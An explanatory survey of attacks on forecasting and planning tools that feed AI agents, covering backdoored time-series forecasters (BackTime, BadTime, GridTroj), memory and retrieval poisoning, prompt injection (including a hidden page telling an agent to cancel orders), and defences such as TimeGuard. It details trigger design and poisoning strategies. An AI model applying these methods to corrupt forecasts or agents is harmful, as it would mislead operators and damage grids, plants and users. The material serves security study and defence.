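# Poisoned Forecasting and Planning Tools for AI Agents, and Why Downstream Agents Trust Them

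## What does it mean to poison a forecasting or planning tool?

In machine learning security, poisoning means deliberately corrupting what a model learns from or consults so that its outputs serve an attacker. A forecasting tool, or forecaster, predicts a quantity or the probability of an event. A planning tool, or planner, turns predictions and other information into a course of action. AI agents now use both. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines these agents as systems with a large language model at the core that plan, call tools, act in an outside environment and adjust to the results. An agent that receives a false forecast can reason correctly from it and still do damage.

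### A solar array, a battery and a purchasing agent

In an invented example, a cold-storage warehouse has rooftop solar panels, a battery that holds 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a grid connection. Each evening, a forecaster predicts the next day's solar production from the panels' recent output and weather data. The planner, which is optimisation software that minimises the electricity bill, uses that prediction to schedule the battery. If the next day is forecast to be dull, it charges the battery overnight, when grid power costs $0.10 per kWh, but before a bright day it leaves the battery empty to store surplus solar power. A purchasing agent built on a language model then reads the schedule, looks up prices and market news, checks its notes from earlier weeks and orders the power.

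Suppose the panels will produce 400 kWh tomorrow but the forecaster predicts 600. The planner leaves the battery empty, and the agent orders no night power. By evening the warehouse is 200 kWh short and pays $0.40 per kWh, or $80, for energy that would have cost $20 the night before. The planner found the cheapest schedule for that forecast and the agent carried it out correctly, so an auditor who examined either of them alone would find no error.

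### Where false information can enter

An attacker has seven places to introduce the error, or one with the same effect on the bill.

| Entry point | In the warehouse | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The archive of past solar readings | Write access to part of the archive, or control of a source that feeds it | Until someone retrains the model on clean data |
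| Model weights | The forecaster's installed file | A role as supplier of the model, or a way to replace the file | Until someone replaces the model; it may survive further training |
| Live readings | Tonight's sensor and weather feed | Control of a sensor or its connection | While the tampering goes on, unless the archive keeps the readings |
| Retrieved documents | Market news the agent looks up | The ability to publish where the search system looks | While the page stays in the index and ranks well |
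| Memory | The agent's notes on suppliers and past weeks | A channel whose content the agent stores | Across sessions, until someone deletes the note |
| Tool results | The reply from a price-lookup service | Control of the service or of the data behind it | One call, unless the agent stores the reply |
| Another agent's report | A maintenance agent's message that the panels are clean | Control of that agent, of what it reads, or of the message channel | One task, or longer if other agents store or repeat it |

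Security researchers traditionally sort attackers by how much they know about the model. A black-box attacker can only submit queries and watch the outputs, a white-box attacker has the weights, and a gray-box attacker has something in between, such as the system's hidden instructions. This scale doesn't fit the lower half of the table well because, as Shahriar and colleagues point out, agents create kinds of access that have little to do with knowing the model. An attacker can write to an agent's memory, publish a page it will retrieve, operate a tool it calls, or send it messages. For example, someone who posts a false market notice doesn't need to know which language model the warehouse uses.

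Corrupting the training process is harder. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such attacks difficult to mount in the real world and lists a handful of documented cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter, and the malware service VirusTotal. None of these was a forecaster, but all three kept updating on fresh input from outsiders, and a solar forecaster that retrains every month on its own saved sensor readings has the same weakness. The taxonomy also describes a similar risk in industrial plants, where operators often retrain intrusion detectors on data from normal running to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during that retraining so that the detector later ignores a real attack.

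The durations in the table are tendencies. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoored models have kept their hidden behaviour through later fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) and through safety training. They also report that in federated learning, where many participants send updates to one shared model, most backdoors disappear once the compromised participants stop contributing regularly. For agents with memory, *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) contrasts a single request, after which the system discards everything it read, with a stored falsehood that returns in every later session on a matching subject. The attacker therefore only needs the agent to store the false statement, even if the agent doesn't believe it at first.

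### Names for the attacks

Data poisoning means adding or altering data that a model will learn from or consult. In the warehouse, the attacker edits the archive so that hazy mornings precede high output, and the retrained forecaster then predicts too much output on hazy days. Many researchers use the term only for attacks on training data. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that "poisoning" has several meanings in the literature.

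Model poisoning means supplying or altering the trained model. For example, the warehouse downloads a free forecaster that somebody has already corrupted. Fendley and colleagues distinguish this from data poisoning, in which the victim runs a sound training procedure on bad data. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the procedure itself and gives the victim the trained model.

Either route can install a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, the corrupted forecaster might predict 600 kWh whenever the sensor reports three identical values at dawn, regardless of the weather. The false forecast is called the target pattern. The predictions are good on all other mornings, so a buyer who tests the model on last year's data finds it accurate. The attacker normally needs access twice, first to plant the response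 and later to present the trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe an exception in which the attacker leaves the later input alone and chooses a trigger that will occur anyway, which in this example might be any foggy Monday.

Input tampering changes the data a model receives in use, but not the model itself. For example, if the attacker inflates tonight's sensor values, a sound forecaster computes 600 from them.

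The last two terms concern text that the purchasing agent reads, and they are easy to confuse. Corpus poisoning places false documents where a search or retrieval system will find them. For example, a fake notice on an energy news site says that evening prices will collapse tomorrow, so the agent delays its order. Prompt injection hides instructions in the material, such as invisible text on the same page that tells the agent to cancel all overnight purchases. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tests both on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched by a search step. One of its manipulations swaps a name or number in the existing text, while another appends a directive to override the model's instructions.

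Vassilev and colleagues classify knowledge base poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text. The grouping is defensible because both attacks depend on control of a resource that the model reads, but it obscures a difference that matters a great deal to anyone building a filter.

### A false fact contains no command

Language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) states that, as a result, position alone does not show whether a piece of text is an instruction, so text from a tool can redirect an agent as easily as text from its user. One common defence is a detector that screens incoming material for commands, but the fake price notice contains no command, only a wrong number.

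Karunanidhi, who helps build a memory system for agents, tested a four-stage screen on it. The screen caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless text full of suspicious-looking words, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories. These were ordinary false statements, for instance that a user has 15 Spotify playlists when the true number is 20. To reject that claim, a screen would already have to know the number of playlists, and then nobody would need the memory. The test covered one system and one kind of falsehood, but the argument applies however well the screen is built.

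A different detector failed in the same way. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to compare a user's question with the retrieved text. It caught 99.4% of attacks in a test set similar to its training data, but almost none in PoisonedRAG, an outside benchmark of fluent fabricated facts. Rai attributes the drop to scope, since the detector is meant to detect instructions that conflict with the user's purpose.

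False text can still be detected by its style. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) generated fake news articles with a language model and filtered them by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The fake articles were so predictable that the filter removed all of them, along with 5% of the genuine news. When Lu and Zhang raised the generator's randomness, detection dropped to 31%. The filter was therefore detecting a style of writing, and would presumably have passed a false article written by a human journalist.

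Commands can still be hard to catch. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that released detectors, at their default settings, raised false alarms on a fifth of harmless tool outputs. When the threshold was set to hold false alarms at 1%, the detectors missed almost every injected output. But on a different benchmark, built around emails and tables, one of the same detectors caught nearly all the injections at the same false-alarm rate.

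### Degradation, manipulation and honest error

An attacker may poison a forecaster to make it useless overall or to make it wrong on one particular day. Vassilev and colleagues call the indiscriminate kind availability poisoning and note that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it, because accuracy drops everywhere. They describe targeted poisoning, which changes the output on a few chosen cases, as notoriously hard to defend against.

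A targeted attack on a forecaster is hard to detect from its average error. Suppose the solar forecaster is normally off by 30 kWh a day, and an attacker makes it wrong by 200 kWh on the one day of the month when evening power costs most. The average error over thirty days rises from 30 to about 36 kWh, which most managers would attribute to weather. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports a similar effect in systems that forecast events from news. Once the model had a single fabricated article in view, it reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that contradicted the article. Average accuracy did not show the harm, even though a forecaster under such an attack is right mostly when the attacker's claim happens to be true.

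Honest errors can look identical to poisoning from outside. Dust on a sensor or an unforeseen bank of fog could also produce a forecast of 600 against an outcome of 400. The NIST taxonomy excludes such flaws because no adversary chose them. The distinction matters in practice because an adversary can time an error for the most expensive evening. It is harder to draw inside the model. Lu and Zhang found their forecasters badly wrong on some questions even without an attack, when genuine coverage pointed the wrong way, as with reports of an apology letter from Zelensky to Trump. They suspect that the models treat any on-topic article as strong evidence. If so, the attacker is exploiting a weakness that already reduces accuracy on real news, and an experiment has to separate the effect of the attack from the errors the model would make without it.

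### How researchers measure the damage

The basic measure for a quantity is forecast error, the distance between prediction and outcome: |600 − 400| = 200 kWh. The mean absolute error is the average of these distances over many days.

Probability forecasts need a different measure. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives the purchasing agent a 20% chance that tomorrow's evening price will pass $0.40. If the price does pass $0.40, this question scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, whereas a forecast of 80% would have scored 0.04. A forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

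A forecaster's Brier score can improve under attack. Only 15% of the questions that Lu and Zhang used resolved to yes, and their main forecasters already leaned too far towards yes. When fake articles pushed one forecaster towards no, its score improved from 0.250 to 0.217 (lower is better), even though the attacker had moved the forecasts as intended.

The flip rate therefore measures only the share of eligible forecasts that an attack moves across 0.5. A forecast is eligible if it was on the opposite side of 0.5 from the attacker's goal before the attack. If 40 forecasts are eligible and 22 cross, the flip rate is 22 / 40 = 55%. Because a move from 0.48 to 0.52 counts as a flip but a much larger move from 0.05 to 0.45 does not, Lu and Zhang also report the directional shift, which is the average movement towards the attacker's goal. They add two controls. First, they ran one forecaster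 twice on the same questions with no attack, and 12% of its forecasts flipped by chance. Second, because any extra article on the topic may move a forecast, they ran a placebo of five balanced articles per question and subtracted its effect.

Attack success rate is the broadest and loosest measure. It is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so 30 wrong orders in 50 attacks give a rate of 60%. Fendley and colleagues define it as the average of a success function over the poisoned test cases, and the attacker chooses that function. In one study any wrong answer may count as a success, while in another only the attacker's chosen answer does, so two rates of 60% need not be comparable. For backdoors, the rate also means little without the model's clean performance (its accuracy when no trigger is present) and the poison rate (the share of the training data that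 is corrupted, such as 0.5% for 50 records in 10,000).

Karunanidhi objects to attack success rate as a measure because an attack can crowd the true records out of an agent's memory without getting its own answer adopted. Such an attack would be scored as a failure even though it ruined the memory. The proposed alternative is the share of normal usefulness that survives. In the memory experiment, accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300 when false statements made up 1.2% of the stored records, so about 35% of normal usefulness survived (0.300 / 0.850).

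## How can a numerical forecaster be corrupted through its data?

A numerical forecaster learns from an archive of past readings. Training software slides a window along the archive, and each position yields one example, with a stretch of history as the input and the readings that came next as the correct answer. The answers come from the archive and nobody writes them by hand, so someone who can edit the archive can change both the inputs and the answers.

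Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, used this to build what they believe is the first backdoor for multivariate forecasting, in which a model predicts many related series at once, such as readings from all the sensors on a road network. Earlier backdoors attacked classifiers, where the attacker only has to swap one label for another. A forecaster outputs a sequence of numbers, so the attacker has to make it produce a whole pattern. Lin and colleagues have traffic control in mind, because cities in several countries already use forecasts to set their traffic lights.

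### How BackTime poisons the archive

The attacker first chooses which series to falsify. The BackTime attack method allows any choice, and in the main experiments the attacker corrupted 30% of the series.

The choice of which moments to poison matters more. Lin and colleagues trained an ordinary forecaster on PEMS03, a set of five-minute readings from 358 road sensors in California, and sorted the moments in the archive into ten groups by the size of the forecaster's error. They then planted a crude trigger in one group at a time and trained a new model on each poisoned archive. The backdoor worked best when planted at the moments with the largest errors, presumably because the earlier readings there are weak predictors and interfere less with the trigger. BackTime therefore runs a clean model over the archive and picks the 3% of moments with the largest errors.

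For each of these moments, a graph network (a neural network that passes information between related items) generates the trigger, a disturbance of four readings in each attacked series. To find related series, BackTime splits the full history of each attacked series into frequencies with a Fourier transform, keeps the slow components such as trends and daily cycles, and links series whose slow components a small learned model scores as similar. A disturbance that works on one road will probably work on a road with similar traffic. The graph network computes the trigger from only the readings just before it, because an attacker who tampers with a live feed must choose the false numbers before the forecaster receives them.

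Early versions of the network kept making the triggers bigger, since a forecaster learns a large jump easily. Lin and colleagues fixed this by passing the output through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by a set limit. They also penalise triggers whose values don't sum to roughly zero, so that the disturbance goes up and down like ordinary noise.

BackTime then overwrites the archive, using the last genuine reading before the trigger as a base. It replaces the next four readings with the base plus the trigger, and the following seven with the base plus the target pattern. If the base in the warehouse's solar archive is 40 kWh, the poisoned archive might continue 41, 39, 41, 39 and then 45, 50, 55, 60, 55, 50, 45. A forecaster that trains on hundreds of such stretches learns to predict a peak after this small wobble.

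### The two-level objective

The attacker designs the trigger, but the victim trains the model, and a trigger is only good if it works on a model that has trained on data containing it. Lin and colleagues express this as one optimisation inside another. Write Hₜ for the window of history that ends at moment t in the poisoned archive, Fₜ for the readings that follow it there, and f(Hₜ; θ) for the forecast of a model with parameters θ. With g for the trigger, p for the target pattern and E for an average over moments, the attacker's problem is:

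> minimise over g: E [ β(t) · A( f(Hₜ; θ′), Fₜ ) ]
>
> where θ′ is the θ that minimises E [ C( f(Hₜ; θ), Fₜ ) ]
>
> subject to max |g| ≤ Δg and max |p| ≤ Δp

The middle line describes the victim's training, where θ′ is the model that best fits the poisoned archive under an ordinary forecasting loss C. In the top line, the attacker looks for the trigger that brings this model's forecast closest to the planted pattern, as measured by the squared error A. The bottom line limits the heights of the trigger and the pattern so that neither stands out.

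The weight β(t) accounts for windows that contain only part of a planted stretch. If the whole trigger lies inside the window's history, β(t) equals the share of the pattern that lies inside its future, so a window whose future contains five of the seven pattern steps gets a weight of 5/7. Otherwise, β(t) is zero.

An exact solution would require training a new forecaster for every candidate trigger. BackTime instead uses a surrogate forecaster that the attacker owns. After a short warm-up on clean data, the attacker alternates between updating the surrogate on the poisoned archive and updating the trigger network against the surrogate. The victim's model can have a different design from the surrogate. On PEMS03, triggers that Lin and colleagues built with one model, FEDformer, also worked on another, TimesNet.

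### How closely the forecasts follow the false pattern

The forecasters in these tests read 12 steps and predicted the next 12, which on PEMS03 is an hour of each. Lin and colleagues report two errors, averaged here over three forecasting models. Clean error is the mean absolute error on untouched inputs. Distance from the pattern is the mean absolute difference between the forecast and the attacker's target, so a small value means a successful attack. For the unpoisoned models, they measured this distance on clean inputs.

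| Dataset | Clean error, unpoisoned | Clean error, poisoned | Distance from pattern, unpoisoned | Distance from pattern, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (electricity transformers) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

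On PEMS03, the poisoned models reproduced the attacker's pattern about as accurately as they forecast real traffic, with an error of 17.52 when the trigger was present and 18.23 when it was absent. The victim would not have noticed the attack from the error on clean data, which rose slightly on two datasets and fell on three. The fall on the weather data was oddly large, which suggests that training runs vary enough to hide small effects of the poison.

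BackTime's elaborate trigger isn't always necessary. A random trigger, repeated throughout the PEMS03 archive, brought FEDformer's forecasts to within 15.70 of the attacker's pattern, compared with 14.05 for BackTime. On TimesNet, the random trigger brought the forecasts no closer, while BackTime cut the distance from 28.63 to 20.83. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses therefore has good reason to choose BackTime's trigger.

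The 3% poisoning rate understates how much of the data changes. The algorithm defines the rate as the share of moments chosen, and the attack rewrites eleven steps for each one. If none of these stretches overlap, the attack changes a third of the steps in the attacked series, or about a tenth of all readings in the archive. The attack still worked on PEMS03 at a poisoning rate of 1.5%.

### Longer horizons and delayed effects

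A false one-hour traffic forecast is enough to disrupt a traffic light, but a planner that schedules a month of power needs a much longer forecast. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly data. This was difficult because the influence of a short trigger fades over hundreds of steps, and the planted stretches make up so little of a long training window that the model may never learn them.

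BadTime places the trigger where the forecaster is most sensitive, so that its influence lasts. A graph network scores how strongly each series influences the one under attack, and the attacker splits the trigger among the most influential series. The attacker inserts each piece at the delay at which its series best predicts the target. For example, temperature may affect electricity demand several hours later, so the attacker would disturb the temperature readings several hours before the false peak in demand. The trigger starts as a copy of real readings that once preceded a shape similar to the false forecast, and the attacker refines it during training.

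BadTime mixes two kinds of poisoned examples to make the small number it uses more effective. In 30% of them, the true future already resembled the target pattern, and in the other 70% it differed as much as possible. With only the first kind, the model could learn to predict the pattern from the surrounding readings instead of the trigger. The attacker also changes the training loss, giving the error on the planted pattern a separate term with its own weight. An ordinary loss would average that error with all the others.

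Xiang and colleagues tested this on seven datasets of electricity, weather and exchange rates with six forecasting models, poisoning 10% of the training examples. At a horizon of 96 steps, the average distance from the false pattern was 0.288 for BadTime and 0.673 for BackTime, on a different scale from the table above. Error on clean data rose by 0.7%. On one dataset of hourly transformer readings, they also tested a horizon of 720 steps, comparing the forecast with the false pattern for the first 396 steps and with the real future for the rest. The distance was 0.505 for BadTime, 0.857 for BackTime and 0.960 for an unpoisoned model. A separate test with 1% of examples poisoned also succeeded. The choice of series mattered most, and spreading the trigger over randomly chosen series removed more than half of the attack's effect.

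BackTime was also easier to detect than its inventors, Lin and colleagues, had found. They ran two anomaly detectors on their poisoned archives and got AUC values between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Xiang and colleagues ran the same two detectors on series poisoned by BackTime and got 0.60 to 0.80 on three of the electricity datasets. For their own triggered inputs, the average AUC stayed between 0.44 and 0.63.

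In BackTime, the false pattern starts immediately after the trigger and at the same moment in every attacked series. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. In its example, an attacker who wants to worsen an evening rush hour sends the trigger at about 18:00. The forecast then shows false congestion on the side roads half an hour after the trigger, so that drivers avoid them, on the main highway an hour after the trigger, and near metro stations later in the evening.

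In this method, which Liu and colleagues call a temporally decoupled backdoor, each attacked series has its own delay, and the attacker writes the pattern into the archive that many steps after the trigger ends. The trigger must encode the delay so that the forecaster can learn it. For each series, the trigger network receives a bell curve centred on the step where the pattern should begin and uses it to shape the trigger. The weight β(t) gains a factor that shrinks exponentially with the delay, so that training concentrates on patterns that begin soon after the trigger. On five datasets, Liu and colleagues report lower error at the attacked positions than the attacks they compared it with, and similar or lower error elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues point out that this attack, like BackTime, handles forecasts of at most 12 steps. With five-minute traffic readings, that is one hour, which is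 too short for the evening that Liu and colleagues describe.

### A backdoor attacker usually needs access twice

The attacker usually needs access to the live readings as well as the training data, because the trigger has to appear in the live readings, and getting it there can be hard. With BackTime's settings on PEMS03, the attacker would have to falsify the latest 20 minutes of readings from about 107 of the 358 road sensors (30%) at once.

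BadTime requires less access at that stage, since its trigger occupies 28 readings in two series, but it requires more beforehand. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker runs an outside training service to which the victim sends its data. The attacker can then change the training procedure, which makes this model poisoning. BackTime and the temporally decoupled attack only require write access to a dataset that the victim will train on.

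Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, consider BadTime's assumptions impractical for this reason. They also object that it assumes control over all input variables, which in practice come from many separate sources. They cite the 2025 version of BadTime, but in the revised version Xiang and colleagues limit the attacker to a few inputs, such as some smart meters or one upstream data feed. This change answers the objection about inputs, and on a network like PEMS03, BackTime now seems to demand more of an attacker in live use than BadTime does. The objection about control of training still applies, although some organizations do outsource training.

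If a system retrains on its own saved readings, as the warehouse's does, an attacker who controls the sensors would have both kinds of access. They could insert the trigger and the pattern into the feed, wait for the system to retrain, and then send the trigger again. But they would have to choose when to poison the data as it arrives, whereas BackTime chooses by examining errors over a finished archive.

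### Tampering with live readings alone

Input tampering exploits weaknesses that a sound model already has, and it is older than the forecasting backdoor. Xiang and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Chen and colleagues that steers the direction, size or timing of a forecast through small changes to the readings. Nguyen and colleagues place *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) in the same family. Its attack targets forecasters built on language models and needs only queries. In a query-only attack, the attacker changes some readings slightly, requests a forecast, keeps the changes that moved it in the desired direction, and repeats.

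An attacker who tampers with inputs does not need to compromise the model beforehand, but has more work to do during the attack. A sound model lacks the built-in trigger of a backdoored one, so the attacker must search for a disturbance that works on the current readings. This search requires querying the forecaster, and its operator could limit or log those queries. Retraining on verified clean data can remove a backdoor, but the retrained model may be just as sensitive to small changes in its input.

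Forecasters built on language models can also be backdoored. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned one to test their own defence. The defence increased the distance between the model's forecasts and the attacker's pattern at least fivefold, and error on clean data changed by 3.8%.

### Training only on the series that look clean

Most backdoor defences were designed for classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen of them to forecasting and found that they worked badly. Those that filter out suspicious training windows failed because the attacker corrupts only some of the series, so most of each window is clean, leaving little for the filter to detect. Others look for examples with unusual patterns of training error, but the errors on poisoned and clean windows became alike within the first few epochs (passes through the training data). Three detectors for triggered live inputs did little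 better than chance.

TimeGuard, their defence, judges each series separately. If the readings from 100 of 358 road sensors look poisoned at some moment, the forecaster can still learn from the other 258. Formally, a mask m(t, c) equals 1 if series c at moment t belongs to a trusted pool and 0 if it doesn't. With e(t, c; θ) as the forecasting error of a model with parameters θ, training minimises the average error over the trusted entries:

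> L(θ) = Σ m(t, c) · e(t, c; θ) / Σ m(t, c)

The hard part is choosing the pool without any verified clean data. TimeGuard combines two tests. For the first, it trains a second model to reconstruct the history from the future, and for each series it keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest reconstruction error. Poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct, because the attacker has altered the archive so that a wobble leads to a peak but has done nothing to ensure that a peak implies an earlier wobble. The second test relies on the attacker reusing one pattern, which makes poisoned windows closely resemble each other around the point where the history ends and the forecast begins. TimeGuard correlates each window with its nearest neighbours and keeps the 20% that resemble their neighbours least.

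TimeGuard starts with a pool of only the entries that pass both tests and trains the forecaster on it for ten epochs. Over the next 90 epochs, it expands the pool to half the data. At each step, it selects the windows that least resemble the untrusted ones and adds those with the lowest forecasting error to the pool.

An attacker could try to make the poisoned windows less alike, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack. They analyse a simplified forecaster that averages past outcomes, giving more weight to those with similar histories, and derive an upper limit on the distance between its forecast and the attacker's pattern. The limit falls as the poisoned histories cluster around the triggered input. They then built an attack to pass both tests. Without a defence, its forecasts on PEMS03 were 15.3 from the pattern, slightly further than BackTime's 14.2. With TimeGuard,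 the distance rose to 30.6 for the new attack and 39.3 for ordinary BackTime, so the new attack was more effective against the defence.

TimeGuard raised clean error on PEMS03 only from 17.6 to 18.0, though training took 58% longer. The best of the thirteen older methods reached a distance of 22.4 from BackTime's pattern and needed verified clean data. Almost all of TimeGuard's gain depends on treating the series separately, since a version that judged whole windows reached only 14.9. TimeGuard did less well on the transformer data (ETTm1), where the distance rose from 0.81 to 1.44, about the same as with the best older method, and clean error went up by 14%. Nguyen and colleagues' headline claim that clean performance stays within 5% therefore doesn't hold on every dataset.

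These distances show that the forecast no longer follows the attacker's pattern, but they don't show that it is accurate. Against a simple random trigger on PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the distance to 104.7. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the forecasts of unpoisoned models on clean inputs were only 35.6 from the same kind of pattern. The two experiments used partly different models, but a gap that large suggests that the defended forecaster may have been badly wrong in some other way when the trigger appeared. A planner that receives such a forecast may still make a poor plan, even though it avoids the one the attacker intended.

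TimeGuard works during training, so it can't help a victim who receives a finished model from a corrupt training service. Xiang and colleagues tested repairs that this victim could try, and measured how far each one moved the model back towards the behaviour of an unpoisoned model. Further training on 5% of the clean data undid between 18% and 52% of BadTime's effect, depending on the dataset. With half of the data, it undid 86% to 95%, but training on that much data repeats much of the work that the victim paid the service to do. Clean error stayed close to normal throughout, so the victim could not use it to check whether the repair had worked.

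## When does a corrupted forecast produce a harmful plan?

Suppose a supplier must meet demand for 100 units tomorrow. Each missing unit costs $10 and each surplus unit costs $1. If the forecast is 90, the planner buys 90 units and the shortage costs $100. If the forecast is 110, the surplus costs $10. Both forecasts are off by 10 units, so they would look equally bad in a record of squared errors. But an attacker who can shift the forecast by 10 units in either direction does ten times as much damage by shifting it down.

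Researchers who study planning call this damage decision regret. It is the cost of the plan made from the forecast minus the cost of the best possible plan, with both costs worked out under what really happens. *DFF* (2025), a paper on training forecasters for this purpose, writes it as:

> regret = f( w\*(ĉ), c ) − f( w\*(c), c )

Here c is the true values, ĉ is the forecast, w\* is the plan the optimiser picks for the values it is given, and f is the cost. The best plan in the example buys exactly 100 units, with no shortage or surplus, so the regrets are $100 and $10. For the warehouse that left its battery empty before a dull day, the regret is $80 − $20 = $60.

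### A large error can leave the plan unchanged

Regret can also be zero when the forecast is badly wrong. For example, suppose a factory has to run for one hour tomorrow, in the morning, at noon or in the evening, when electricity will cost $20, $50 and $80 per megawatt-hour. One false forecast adds $100 to every price. The morning still looks cheapest, so the factory runs then and loses nothing. Another false forecast swaps the morning and evening prices. Its average error is only $40, but the factory runs in the evening and pays $60 per megawatt-hour more than it had to.

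Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, found the same thing in simulated industrial plants that shift production towards hours when electricity is cheap. A neural network predicted the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power and the previous day's prices. An optimiser then scheduled production. The attacker had full access to the network's weights and tampered with its inputs. An untargeted attack moved the predicted prices as far as possible from the original prediction. A "mirror" attack moved them towards an upside-down copy of the day's price curve, so that expensive hours looked cheap.

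The untargeted attack caused forecast errors two to three times larger than the mirror attack did, but it cost the plants less. At the highest strength tested, the untargeted attack left a model plant with more than 70% of its savings from shifting production, while the mirror attack left it with almost none.

Kortmann and Cramer explain this with the geometry of the scheduling problem, a linear program that minimises a linear cost subject to linear limits, such as the size of the storage tank. These limits define a many-sided shape of possible schedules, with the cheapest schedule at one of its corners. False prices do harm only if they make a different corner look cheapest. The untargeted attack mostly moved the whole price curve up or down. Because the plant has to make a fixed amount each day, this adds about the same sum to the cost of every schedule and does not change their ranking.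 The mirror attack did change the ranking, because it changed which hours looked cheap.

A plant that can adjust its production more also shifts more of it in response to a false forecast. Without an attack, the most flexible version of the model plant saved 8.3% of its electricity bill and the least flexible saved 3.2%, but under strong attacks the most flexible version lost more money. The effect also depended on the season. Solar power gives summer prices a pronounced daily shape that was hard for the mirror attack to invert, so flexible scheduling still saved money in summer even at the highest attack strength, while in winter the savings fell to around zero.

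The attacks that wiped out the savings were also easy to see. Kortmann and Cramer judged by eye that a person might overlook input changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation. Within that limit, four simulated electrolysis plants each kept more than 90% of their savings. For a 100-megawatt hydrogen plant, the mirror attack added €40,900 to one month's bill, compared with savings of €896,000. At five times that strength, it added €785,500, and an aluminium plant would have done better to ignore the forecast and run at a constant rate.

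This is reassuring about crude attacks, but the mirror is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for a particular plant's storage or limits. Kortmann and Cramer expect that a better-designed target could do more harm.

### From forecast error to operating cost

Early work on poisoning regression, in which a model fits a numerical formula to past data, aimed to increase forecast error. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) searched for the poisoned data that would increase it most. In its medical case study, the attack changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by an average of 139% for half the patients. Because the prediction in that setting is itself the decision, the size of the error is a fair guide to the harm.

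On a power grid, a corrupted forecast does harm through the optimiser that uses it to plan. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and Tan (2019) falsified only the temperature data that an electricity demand forecaster takes from online weather services. They could push the forecast up or down without knowing anything about the forecaster or the grid. The false forecasts raised generation costs and caused load shedding, where the operator cuts off some customers. A follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), extended the simulations from a single point on the grid to whole test networks.

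In *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting* (2023), Chen, Sun and colleagues describe an attack that tries to raise a power grid's operating cost as much as possible while changing its inertia forecast as little as possible. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to hold the grid's frequency steady after a sudden imbalance. Wind and solar power supply little of it, so operators forecast how much they will have and schedule around it. They tested the attack on a model of the British power system. Inertia forecasting relies on third-party data such as weather forecasts, as *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) points out, so the false data could come from outside.

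*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further and describes limits of the earlier method. That method poisoned a linear regression model, whose simple structure let the attacker calculate how a change in the data would alter the cost. The calculation doesn't carry over to the Transformer networks that now dominate forecasting. The earlier method also poisoned half of the training examples, chosen at random, and only scaled the forecast values by a fixed factor.

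A possible remedy for cost-oriented poisoning is to train the forecaster on regret as well, but such a forecaster can still be poisoned. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) introduced a training loss that measures the error in the decision, and this gave better plans on shortest-path and investment problems. The forecaster learns to avoid the errors that most worsen decisions, but the loss measures those decisions only on the training data, which the attacker has changed. *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making* (2022) studied attacks on the final decision, both when the predictor is trained separately and when it is trained together with the optimiser. A survey, *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), reports that effective poisoning attacks exist for joint training too, and that poison designed for separate training can transfer to it.

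### How GridTroj designs the false forecast

GridTroj, the attack in *Mind the Intention*, combines the cost-oriented objective with a forecasting backdoor. Its victim operates a distribution network, the local part of a power grid, and plans each day from forecasts of solar and wind output. GridTroj searches for a target pattern that will ruin the plan, whereas in BackTime and BadTime the attacker picks a simple pattern by hand and trains the model to reproduce it.

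The search begins with timing. The forecast covers 96 steps of 15 minutes, or one day. GridTroj divides it into segments, inflates one segment at a time by up to 30%, and runs the planner on each altered forecast. With J for the planner's objective, s for the start of a segment, and λ for the inflation, it solves:

> maximise over s: J( forecast with the segment at s multiplied by 1 + λ ) − J( original forecast )

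J has to mean the network's actual cost, because a forecast of extra free solar power would make any plan look cheaper. Chen, Xie and colleagues found that overestimates did more damage than underestimates.

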